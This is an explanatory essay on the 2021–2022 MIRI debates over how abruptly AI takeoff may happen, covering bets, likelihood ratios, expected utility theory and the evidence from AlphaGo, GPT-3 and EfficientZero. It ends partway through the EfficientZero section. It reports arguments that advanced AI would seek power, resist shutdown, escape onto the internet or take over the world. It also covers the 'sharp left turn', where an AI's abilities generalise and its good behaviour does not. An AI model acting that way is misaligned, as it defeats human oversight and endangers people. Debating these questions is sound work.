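# Demands for bets and near-term predictions in the 2021–2022 MIRI takeoff debates

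## The two views of AI takeoff and the reason for asking for bets

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to having overwhelming power over it. Researchers who fear that AI might take over the world have long disagreed about how abrupt takeoff will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for an abrupt takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In autumn 2021 he debated the question again with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano held the gradualist view that AI's abilities and effects grow along fairly regular trends up to and through takeoff.

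Much of their argument was about what anyone could observe before takeoff that would show which of them was right. Christiano and other critics kept asking Yudkowsky for forecasts that could be checked later. They got few, and the overlap between the two views helps explain why.

### The conversations

MIRI opened several private Discord channels and invited researchers from other organisations. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists participants including Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs came out. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the first talks. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, corrected typos and a handful of confusing sentences in the logs, then posted them. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, he grouped them into three parts: mostly Ngo debating Yudkowsky,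 then mostly Christiano debating Yudkowsky, then a mixture.

The dates below come from MIRI's own index, apart from the first and the last two.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Christiano publishes the essay "Takeoff Speeds" |
| 5–14 September 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, and what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence predicts |
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky comments on "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage, then debates Christiano live |
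| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continue; Shulman and Yudkowsky talk on the 21st and 22nd |
| 23 September – 2 October | Open discussion of how to forecast technology |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano and Yudkowsky finish, partly on near-term predictions |
| 22 November | The "Takeoff Speeds" debate goes online |
| 2 March 2022 | With all the logs out, MIRI hosts a public question session |

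The last rows overlap because MIRI (2021) published the September debate while Christiano and Yudkowsky were still talking in private. From then on they also argued publicly in long comment threads on the forum LessWrong. Some of the most specific forecasts appeared there, including the only recorded pair of probabilities, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

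### Slow takeoff and fast takeoff

In one of those comments, Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as one in which "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly".

Christiano expected AI systems in any given line of work to become gradually more useful until their output was comparable to human output. In programming, for example, there would be bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on. From that crossover, one can estimate the time to takeoff by asking how long AI takes to become twice as impactful. Christiano guessed something like a year, certainly not weeks. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the doubling time shortens to six months, then three. This view rests on an economic argument. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take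 over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a weaker AI and made enormous profits with it. So by the time the stronger AI is trained, the weaker one should already exist and should already be changing the economy.

Yudkowsky doubted nearly every link in that chain. Small changes in design can produce enormous changes in effect, and his stock example was a nuclear pile. If each generation of neutrons produces 0.999 times as many in the next, the reaction dies out; at 1.001 it grows without limit until something stops it. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have and nothing like a tenth of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness from the start, and so are unlikely to leave such a large gain lying around. Yudkowsky granted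 that this should change the curve somewhat, but thought the human case still showed that a small addition can open up a great many abilities at once. (In 2022 Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to a moment of this kind, at which the AI's abilities spread to new domains and its good behaviour doesn't.)

He also expected that most of what AI could offer while still under development would go unused in the economy. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, and the rest of the wait is trials and approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to economic output. An AI able to overpower governments would not face this limit, because it would not need their approval.

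Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept that some quantity underlying AI progress rises steadily. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity, a jump well beyond the earlier trend, in the things people notice and care about, and he thought it likely that AI's underlying abilities would jump as well.

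"Takeoff Speeds" put the gradualist claim in a checkable form. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast, or hard, takeoff, AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful without that earlier stretch of large economic change.

To illustrate the test, suppose the world produces 100 units in one year and then 106, 118, 140 and 200 in the next four. Output has doubled in four years, so if it reaches 400 in the fifth, the four-year doubling came first and the takeoff counts as slow. Now suppose output runs 100, 103, 106, 109, 113 and then jumps to 226. The one-year doubling comes after only 13 percent growth over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. Yudkowsky expected something more extreme than the second series: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He still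 accepted the test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days could count as the first one-year doubling. On those terms, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

"Slow" takeoff is slow only compared with fast takeoff. World output now takes roughly 25 years to double, and doubling it in four would require growth of about 19 percent a year, which has never happened worldwide. Yudkowsky objected to the essay's description of slow takeoff as AI having a large impact sooner. The impact would come longer before superintelligence, but usually not at an earlier date.

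Perfectly smooth progress can fail the test, which is a weakness for anyone hoping to settle the argument with it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily and hardly register in world output until it was about to become transformative. A reply there, evidently by Christiano, includes a calculation of where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. World output then first doubles within a year when AI goes from equalling human output to three times it. Four years before that year began, AI was producing about one percent as much as people were, so with ordinary human growth included, the world economy has already slightly more than doubled. The takeoff is therefore slow, but only just. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces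 only an eighth as much as people do, and total output has grown by only about a quarter over the previous four years. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew smoothly throughout.

Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. During the debates he gave about a 30 percent chance to fast takeoff by this definition, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the wilder kind of world Yudkowsky had in mind. The later reply raises the first figure to 40–50 percent, with nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary.

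Quite a lot hangs on the answer, practically speaking. With a slow takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten explains, people will see that something enormous is under way while there is still time to test weaker systems and bring governments in. With a fast one, the technical work of making AI safe has to be ready beforehand, without much trial and error. (Christiano did not think a slow takeoff was safe. He regarded the danger from AIs with the wrong goals as almost independent of speed.)

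### Why the two views are hard to tell apart beforehand

Yudkowsky himself pointed out that "business as usual" and "things continue smoothly" are much the same forecast for next year. Both men knew the methods of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, who start by extending the existing trend unless there's a reason not to. When asked whether computer chips would keep improving on schedule for three more years, Yudkowsky said he would predict that too. His confident claims were about the endgame, the last stage, when AI systems can take over the world or soon will be able to. He claimed to know little about the time before that.

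They also watched different things. Christiano preferred quantities such as revenue, investment and scores on standard tests. Yudkowsky cared about what an AI could newly do, and said that caring about world output felt "pretty alien" to him. A forecast of a coding assistant's earnings was therefore natural for Christiano but nearly irrelevant to Yudkowsky.

Even the takeoff test can settle the dispute only in Christiano's favor while there is still time to use the answer. A four-year doubling of world output would be a striking success for his view. If Yudkowsky is right, no such doubling will happen, but the years without one will look like any others until the world ends. Christiano acknowledged this unfairness when they discussed a bet on economic growth, telling Yudkowsky "you don't get to win until doom".

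None of this would have bothered Christiano much if Yudkowsky had made claims only about the endgame. But Yudkowsky also said that recent AI history had supported his view and repeatedly surprised people who thought like Christiano. Christiano replied that these positions are inconsistent. If the two methods agree about everything before the endgame, nothing that has happened so far can favour one over the other. But if they disagree somewhere earlier, it should be possible to say where and to state the disagreement in numbers.

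### How a forecast becomes evidence

Numbers are necessary because an event favours one view over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first view. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the event's probability under the first view by its probability under the second. A ratio of two to one is one bit of evidence. Ratios from separate events multiply and bits add, so two events with ratios of two to one give a combined ratio of four to one, or two bits.

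Christiano used made-up figures to illustrate the kind of exchange he wanted. In his example, Yudkowsky gives a 20 percent chance that something crazy happens in a given area, and Christiano gives 5 percent. If it happens, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by four to one, and a reader who had been evenly split between them should now be at 80 percent for him. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 95 to 80 in Christiano's favour, which is only a quarter of a bit and moves the same reader to about 54 percent for him. Christiano expects to gain this small amount of evidence nearly every time. After five such questions with no surprises, he is ahead by about 2.4 to one. With one surprise in the five, Yudkowsky is ahead by two to one. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that the questions are independent. Five questions that all depend on whether one company has a good year provide less evidence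 than five independent ones.

If both had said 20 percent, the ratio would be one to one whatever happened, and the outcome would not show who forecasts better. Vague statements have a similar problem. Yudkowsky said of several possibilities that he "wouldn't be especially surprised" by them, and Christiano complained that this could mean almost any number. A bet here is mainly a way to get two people to commit to different numbers about the same thing, so no money needs to change hands. At several points the two spoke instead of winning "Bayes points" (after Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence).

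If Yudkowsky had been almost certain of a fast takeoff and one occurred, the evidence would favor him over Christiano, who gave it 30 percent, by a little over three to one. That is less than he would have gained from the single hypothetical surprise above. A few modest, well-chosen disagreements could therefore have given readers more evidence than the takeoff itself, and years earlier.

If two people didn't record their probabilities before an event, others have to guess what each would have said, and both now know the outcome. Even honest people remember the developments that suited their view more readily than the ones that didn't, and a loose theory can fit most outcomes afterwards. Yudkowsky made this objection to gradualists, saying that after a surprise somebody can always find a graph on which it lies along a straight line. Christiano thought the objection applied at least as well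 to Yudkowsky's claims about the past. He said he had joined the discussion to get real predictions on the record, so that in five years they would not both be saying "yeah, in hindsight this looks like evidence for my view".

People can disagree about what a forecast predicted even when it was published in advance with figures. During the September talks, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about one that the roboticist Hans Moravec had published 33 years earlier, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a humanlike mind would take ten trillion operations a second, and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would offer this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI for around 2010. Christiano read it as pointing to about 2030, which from Yudkowsky's own standpoint would make Moravec one of the better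 forecasters of the time. When they looked up the passage, they found both dates.

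## Ngo asks what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted in advance

Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden takeoff rests on a general theory of intelligence, and Ngo wanted to know how that theory had performed so far. When they argued about this on 14 September 2021, Ngo started from an older idea of Yudkowsky's, which AI progress had since bypassed.

### Recursive self-improvement

That idea was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter, the smarter version is better at redesigning itself, and so on. It was Yudkowsky's most powerful argument against Hanson in 2008. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, then made AI far more capable without AI rewriting itself. Developers mostly used more chips. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted a powerful abstraction too much and had given too little thought to how messy such abstractions become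 in the real world. He suspected Yudkowsky of doing the same with consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions for their outcomes. Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to do something very hard, such as inventing a new field of engineering, will be so strongly consequentialist that it is likely to end the world.

Yudkowsky admitted a different mistake. He said he had concentrated so hard on answering Hanson that he never considered how Hanson's objections might fail earlier, for a more boring reason. He compared himself to a company that prepares to serve a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app, even though its theory about serving a million users may have been fine. He also said he had only ever claimed that self-improvement would take an AI much further once it was already smart, and that he still believed this.

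Ngo replied that using a theory to forecast the world also requires the premise that nothing else will make the theory irrelevant. If that premise is false, the forecast is wrong even if the theory is sound. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should state such premises explicitly. Ngo then said that someone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have become less confident about self-improvement, even without knowing what the revolution would be. By the same reasoning, he argued, the chance of another surprise should reduce confidence about consequentialism.

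Yudkowsky thought another revolution was quite possible, but he rejected the hope that it would happen to bring the particular benefit people needed. He compared this hope to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball was right. He still advised people to prepare for an unexpected "miracle". When Ngo pressed him for the probability that one would save humanity, he put it below 10 percent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

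The deep learning surprise made AI powerful sooner, so it offers little comfort to anyone who hopes that messiness will make things safer. But it does matter for takeoff. Yudkowsky has acknowledged elsewhere that if AI can get a long way through scale alone, it might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any self-improvement explosion. That is a step towards Christiano's picture, prompted by an event that Yudkowsky's theory had not led him to expect.

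### Expected utility theory

The more technical idea behind consequentialism is expected utility theory, which describes an agent that gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. For example, it would choose an even chance of a utility of 100 or 0, which comes to 50, over a certain utility of 40.

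The usual reason for expecting a smart agent to behave this way is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will pay a penny to swap tea for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to get the tea back. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out the resulting argument about AI in three steps. First, theorems show that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility will sometimes follow a strategy when a plainly better one is available. Second, sufficiently advanced AIs won't do that. Third, their choices will therefore fit expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, names Yudkowsky among the inspirations for an argument of this kind.

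People who accept the conclusion often then infer that such an AI will seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down. Each step is open to dispute, and according to the title of the first essay, the theorems needed for the first step do not exist.

### What the theory had predicted

Ngo asked whether economics had supplied successful predictions for the theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since humans had evolved to run around the savanna and yet went to the moon. Ngo said he was asking about predictions. Yudkowsky replied that those were rare because people had usually made the same predictions earlier on shallower grounds.

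Yudkowsky compared expected utility theory to evolutionary psychology, which explains the human mind by natural selection. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. That impresses nobody because everybody already knew it, but without natural selection there is no reason why organisms should want sex instead of, say, rolling down hills. He said expected utility theory makes equally obvious predictions. People want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and try to get what they want by the routes they expect to work. If a regulation stops somebody making money one way, they will look for another.

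Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory, since likelihood ratios don't depend on when the theory was written down. Ngo accepted that fitting past data was important evidence. But he worried that people who already know the data tend to overestimate how much it favours an elegant theory, and he thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky objected that a theory fits everything only when someone derives its predictions incorrectly. Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly.

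Nearly every view of the mind implies that people want some things more than others, so observing that they do gives a likelihood ratio close to one. Such obvious facts about people do little to separate Yudkowsky's theory from the rival that matters here, the view that an AI could become very capable as a collection of skills, without strong goals of its own. The moon landing is better evidence because it shows a general ability reaching far beyond the conditions that produced it, but it is evidence about only one species.

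Yudkowsky said there were only two major data points about general intelligence, natural selection and humans. People could reason carefully from those, or profess modesty while relying on some other, unstated theory. Ngo thought that having so little data made the lack of successful predictions more serious. Yudkowsky said he would have loved a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, but he didn't have one. With a theory as good as thermodynamics, he would tell people that their perpetual motion machine couldn't work. Without one, he said what seemed likely and watched for a miracle.

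For comparison, Yudkowsky also asked for a novel prediction that probability theory had made. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, though he thought this would be too easy and had little to do with what would appear inside an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with the broad mental abilities of a human). Ngo thought such examples were better than nothing.

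A commenter later took up the suggestion and pointed to reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. Its central formula, the Bellman equation, sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the best value expected next, and DeepMind used it to build systems that play Atari games. This shows that expected utility is useful for building agents, but not that an AI built another way will end up maximizing it.

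Yudkowsky made one forecast about trained AIs, which was that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and will usually, roughly, multiply the two to allocate its limited resources. Ngo repeated that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded.

Later that day, Yudkowsky questioned whether Ngo had also asked what detailed predictions the theories in "Takeoff Speeds" had made. He said much of that essay explains why its theories shouldn't be expected to fit even the known history of human evolution. This was a fair complaint about consistency, but it is weaker as a defence because the essay does contain a test that its view could fail, and Christiano was offering to bet.

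### Bacteria as a test

In the comments under the published log, one reader asked what a nontrivial prediction of expected utility theory would look like. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, answered with an example about bacteria. He hadn't seen experimental results on it, so he offered the example as an advance prediction.

A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other resources, and it can often make one from another by several routes. If it can turn A into B and B back into A, and the round trip burns energy, it should not do both at once. Wentworth generalised this to any number of reactions. He predicted that, at any given time, it should be possible to assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more in total than its products.

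Suppose a cell has three reactions. The first turns A plus one unit of energy into B, the second turns B into C, and the third turns C back into A. If all three run at once, the cell loses a unit of energy each cycle and ends up back at A. No set of values in which energy is worth something fits this behavior, because B would have to be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, C at least as much as B, and A at least as much as C. Now suppose the cell switches off the third reaction. Values of 1 for A, 1 for the energy, 2 for B and 3 for C fit what it does. They also explain why the third reaction is off, since it would turn something worth 3 into something worth 1. A biologist who measured all three reactions running strongly together in an energy-starved cell would have found a violation.

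Wentworth's second and less developed prediction added probability to utility. It was about stored resources such as fat, whose value should be an average over the environments the organism may face, with consistent weights. Suppose one store is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, and the cell treats it as worth 4. That implies a weight of one quarter on famine. A second store, worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, should then be worth 3 to the cell. If the cell treats it as worth 5, which implies a weight of three quarters, the two decisions are inconsistent.

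Wentworth had said that an apparent violation would probably mean the cell was getting some benefit from the waste that biologists hadn't yet understood. Another commenter objected that this sounded like a way to keep the theory whatever happened. Wentworth replied that this explanation could be tested too. If researchers investigated the anomaly and found no hidden benefit, he would count it as a very big strike against expected utility theory. He also said in advance that he expected exceptions in cells' signalling networks, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly.

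That makes it a real prediction, though a slightly vague one, because it sets no limit on how long researchers must look before giving up. Ngo welcomed it as a very useful example and thought collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky and everybody else.

A successful prediction about bacteria would support the claim that strong selection produces efficient use of resources. But it would be only distant evidence for the frightening part of Yudkowsky's forecast, which concerns machines that steer the world towards outcomes. Bacteria don't plan, and Wentworth himself distinguished consistent trade-offs from consequentialism, saying that either could in principle occur without much of the other.

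### Yudkowsky's own record and the credit to Amodei

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind", and added that on his model he wasn't supposed to know this, apart from rare flashes of predictability.

Ngo had also asked whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to be the person who had made "something like an advance prediction about it". He didn't say what Amodei had predicted or when. He said that Amodei's view seemed close to Christiano's. But he still didn't believe that anyone could reach human-level performance simply by enlarging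 the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), well over a thousand times GPT-3's size. Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language models in the summer of 2018, but didn't know how far OpenAI's internal work had got by then.

Yudkowsky thus treated advance prediction as a reason to give a view credit, and he gave that credit to an opponent, Amodei. This is compatible with what he had told Ngo in September, when he said only that a theory without such predictions could still have value. But by the standard he applied, Amodei had earned credit on this question that Yudkowsky had not.

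In a document on which he and Yudkowsky had exchanged comments, Ngo argued that memorising patterns shades gradually into general intelligence. He thought this view fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's did, but conceded that his case was weaker because he made it after that success. Before the GPT models, he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position.

The two then looked for a test on which their predictions would differ. Ngo proposed letting people around the 10th percentile of intelligence study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. He asked whether 0.5, 5 or 50 percent of people could win. Yudkowsky replied with a shrug and objected to the comparison, because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. Ngo next imagined a later model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a system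 could do this with arguments it had read and still be unable to do science. He said well-reviewed scientific papers wouldn't settle it either, because he didn't trust the reviewers, and he recalled that three MIT students had already fooled journals with machine-generated nonsense. Ngo said this position was not unreasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed.

Ngo explicitly predicted in advance that mathematics is like the board game Go, so that an AI can master it by "shallow" means, without the deep general thinking that Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky had the same sense, though he thought mathematics was perhaps less shallow than Go. He had also written on Ngo's document that he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world. Such a success would not favour either view, because both men allowed for it.

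Yudkowsky went a little further on science, saying he was pretty sure he would not read a headline about GPT-4 writing reasonable and correct science papers. He thought the same would largely hold for a GPT-5 that was GPT-3 with more layers and more training. He couldn't absolutely rule out that somebody would find a way to get such papers from shallow methods within five years. But he said that if a system did write them, he would wonder whether its shallow learning had added up to something deep. The papers alone would therefore not settle that question, and he and Ngo never agreed on a way to measure depth.

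### Whether the demand fits

Yudkowsky gave his fullest objection in the comment thread. He wrote that Newton's theory of gravity was a claim about the physical world, which astronomers could use to find Neptune. Probability theory is a tool for organising thought, so he found it odd to expect a similar discovery from it. He thought Ngo should ask how anyone knows that a real system will come close to the abstraction. Another commenter, dxu, added that Ngo ought to explain where he thought expected utility theory would fail.

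The distinction is a good one, but it helps Yudkowsky only with the mathematics. That a trained AI will come close to being an expected utility maximiser is a claim about the world, much as Newton's was, and the forecast of catastrophe depends mostly on it. Ngo put the burden of proof on the person with the theory because many people claim deep links between AI and something else, such as capitalism or cultural evolution, and their theories are usually loose enough to fit most outcomes. He compared being asked how expected utility theory is wrong about AI to being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. He wanted advance predictions for the same reason that people ask for bets, to separate real predictions from explanations made up afterwards.

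Ngo said that a full explanation of the theory would be even better than a confirmed advance prediction, but Yudkowsky thought some of the relevant details were too dangerous to publish. He said that if a theory of how to reach AGI is true, stating it is a disservice to the world, and if it is false, no sound argument can rest on it. He may be right about the danger, but withholding the details leaves other people with little basis for judging his theory. One reader, commenting on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, a post that tries to reconstruct his method, said that his side of the debates could be reduced to "Trust me". Someone replied that readers could check which past successes Yudkowsky's principles are meant to summarise, whether those successes can really be derived from the principles, and whether the principles rule out much on new problems. They admitted that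 this was a lot of work.

Yudkowsky's theory did rule some things out. When asked in September what was the hardest thing people could get an AI to do before the end of the world, he said that no AI would put two strawberries on a plate that were identical down to the level of cells, because the first system able to do that would probably end the world. That prediction is clear, but nobody could check it in time to use the answer. He claimed little about what would come earlier, and he pointed out that in 2014 he hadn't known that AI would master Go in two years.

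His forecast about trained AIs is more promising as a test, because AIs now solve many problems that no human had solved. Researchers could offer such a system many choices between uncertain outcomes and see whether one set of weights accounts for all its choices. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* argues that the expected utility picture has received very little support, and some contrary evidence, since the rise of large language models. Yudkowsky could reply that those models were not yet capable enough, or that he had only said "tend to", "usually" and "roughly". To make the forecast testable, he would have had to say how capable an AI must be, and how inconsistent its choices must be, to count as evidence against it.

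## The dispute over AlphaGo, GPT-3 and EfficientZero as evidence

Although Yudkowsky had few advance predictions to show Ngo, he thought that recent AI history favoured him over the gradualists. In the public comments he described people who had accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 and were then "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes). Christiano found this condescending and wrong. He said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied, and that AlphaGo was "very unsurprising". Neither man had recorded probabilities for these events beforehand, so they had to argue about how far each event had departed from earlier progress.

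### AlphaGo

AlphaGo was DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Some of its neural networks evaluated positions, others suggested moves, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Two months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

Yudkowsky reacted publicly that January, well before the 2021 debate. He called the result a warning sign and wrote that, going by DeepMind's own paper, it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He also counted it against the belief that progress always stays on a smooth exponential. He hadn't predicted the event, however, and told Christiano that in 2015 he could not have said that Go would break above its trend. Superforecasters gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee. Yudkowsky didn't disagree at the time,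 though he grew nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy their way out of a bet on it. In 2021 he thought his view left more room for such surprises than gradualism did, even though it couldn't predict where they would occur.

Christiano wanted to look at the curve of playing strength over time. Go players measure strength in stones, each roughly one amateur rank. Citing a report on MIRI's own website, Christiano said that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 the best programs played at the level of a strong amateur. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which is more or less on trend, and one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. Professional ranks lie close together, so the best humans were then only another stone or two away, and on these figures overtaking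 them was no great jump.

Christiano was less comfortable with AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without studying human games. He first estimated that it was about five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated using Elo, a rating system in which a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated the new system some 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the usual rate but took five, which put AlphaGo Zero eleven years ahead. Some of the lead came from extra hardware, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences in strength. He settled on about ten years and granted that this was a lot bigger than five.

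Yudkowsky remembered Go programs' climb from strong amateur to top professional in four years as an enormous leap, and he suspected that somebody had tried different units until one made the leap look ordinary. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo and that he had graphed Go progress in 2014, before AlphaGo. This answers the charge of hindsight for the trend line, but it doesn't remove the ten-year lead.

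Yudkowsky said the first AlphaGo had shocked him most and AlphaGo Zero rather less. But the first AlphaGo was close to schedule on Christiano's curve, and most of the departure from that curve came later, above the human level, where fewer people were paying attention.

Christiano attributed the lead to money and effort. Hardly anyone had invested in playing better Go until DeepMind put more engineering into it than any earlier project had, and he expected quick gains when a serious team enters a neglected field. He asked Yudkowsky what he thought the same graph would look like for chess, which many more people had worked on. Yudkowsky guessed at a small jump for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then a levelling off, then another jump for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion about it. AlphaGo therefore did little to settle the dispute. It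 shows that progress can jump in neglected fields, which Christiano already believed, and the two men still disagreed about whether dangerous AI would come from such a field.

### GPT-3 and perplexity

GPT-3 raised a different problem. Its progress was fairly smooth by one measure, and people disagreed about whether that measure mattered.

The measure is perplexity, the number of equally likely words that a language model is, in effect, choosing among when it predicts the next one. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Researchers often express this in bits, in this case two bits per word. Lower values mean better predictions.

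Matthew Barnett, who writes forecasting questions about AI, posted a graph of perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-3 was somewhat below the trend line. He estimated that the field would have reached GPT-3's perplexity in another year or two at the ordinary rate of progress. He attributed much of the excitement to OpenAI's marketing, but withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for his essays on scaling neural networks, pointed out that OpenAI had merely posted a paper.

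Gwern's main reply was that a trend doesn't continue by itself. Each technique improves along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a long straight trend is made up of successive sigmoids. If nobody finds the next technique, the trend stops. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with the technology industry's profits, which might grow steadily for decades while the main source of growth shifts from personal computers to smartphones to cryptocurrency. Someone who sees only the total would find each invention boring. On this view, GPT-3 was important because it showed that scaling still worked, when many people had expected it to stop working.

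That point is compatible with gradualism, as Christiano said. In his view, pessimists had weak arguments for expecting the trend to break, and it continued, so GPT-3 proved wrong only the people who had refused to extrapolate.

Gwern's other argument, which is harder to answer, was that nobody can tell from perplexity which abilities a model will have. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and nothing on the perplexity graph marked where this would start. Nor is it obvious why a model that scores 0.80 bits per character should be useful when one that scores 0.90 is largely useless. He imagined asking a forecaster who draws such lines at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, which ability would come next, and how low the score must go to support a business worth billions. The forecaster could answer only that the line keeps going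 down. When Gwern asked for a link to anybody who had said in 2018 what GPT-3 would be able to do, Barnett admitted that he had none, though he thought this was a far more specific question than whether the overall level was predictable.

Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He compared gradualism to a shell game in which people point to a smooth underlying trend, then switch to promising that the changes everyone sees will be smooth too. He wanted to know when events like the moon landing would happen, but felt he was hearing about trends like the growth of human brains.

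Barnett replied that researchers also measure performance on particular tasks, and that those measures often follow perplexity quite closely. In a Google paper about a chatbot, human raters judged whether the chatbot's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, and the scores rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He accepted that some abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, might appear abruptly, but he expected such cases to be much harder to find than smooth ones. He also thought the lack of forecasts would count against gradualists only if they had said GPT-3's abilities wouldn't come.

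Christiano said he didn't need to infer abilities from perplexity, because he would extrapolate the abilities themselves. He offered forecasts of the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, and its score on any existing benchmark. He said Yudkowsky could propose something else measurable if he cared about none of these. Christiano regarded the sudden spikes that Gwern described as basically artifacts of how people measure.

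One commenter suggested how both sides could be right about arithmetic. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI released no long series of models between them. An ability can improve smoothly with model size and still appear to jump if developers go straight to a model a hundred times larger. This is worrying if the ability is dangerous, because there may be no intermediate model in which people could notice it early.

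Gwern showed that gradualists had not foreseen the abilities that made GPT-3 interesting. This weakens the claim that smooth trends give useful warning, but it lends little support to Yudkowsky's position, since he had not forecast those abilities either and credited Amodei with doing so.

### EfficientZero

The third case, EfficientZero, appeared while the debate was still going on. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the program, which learns Atari video games from very little play. The Atari 100k test allows 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours. EfficientZero reached 190.4 percent of human performance on average across the games and 116 percent at the median game. According to an online explainer, *EfficientZero*, the previous best program had managed about 41 percent at the median, and the humans in the comparison had also had about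 two hours to practise.

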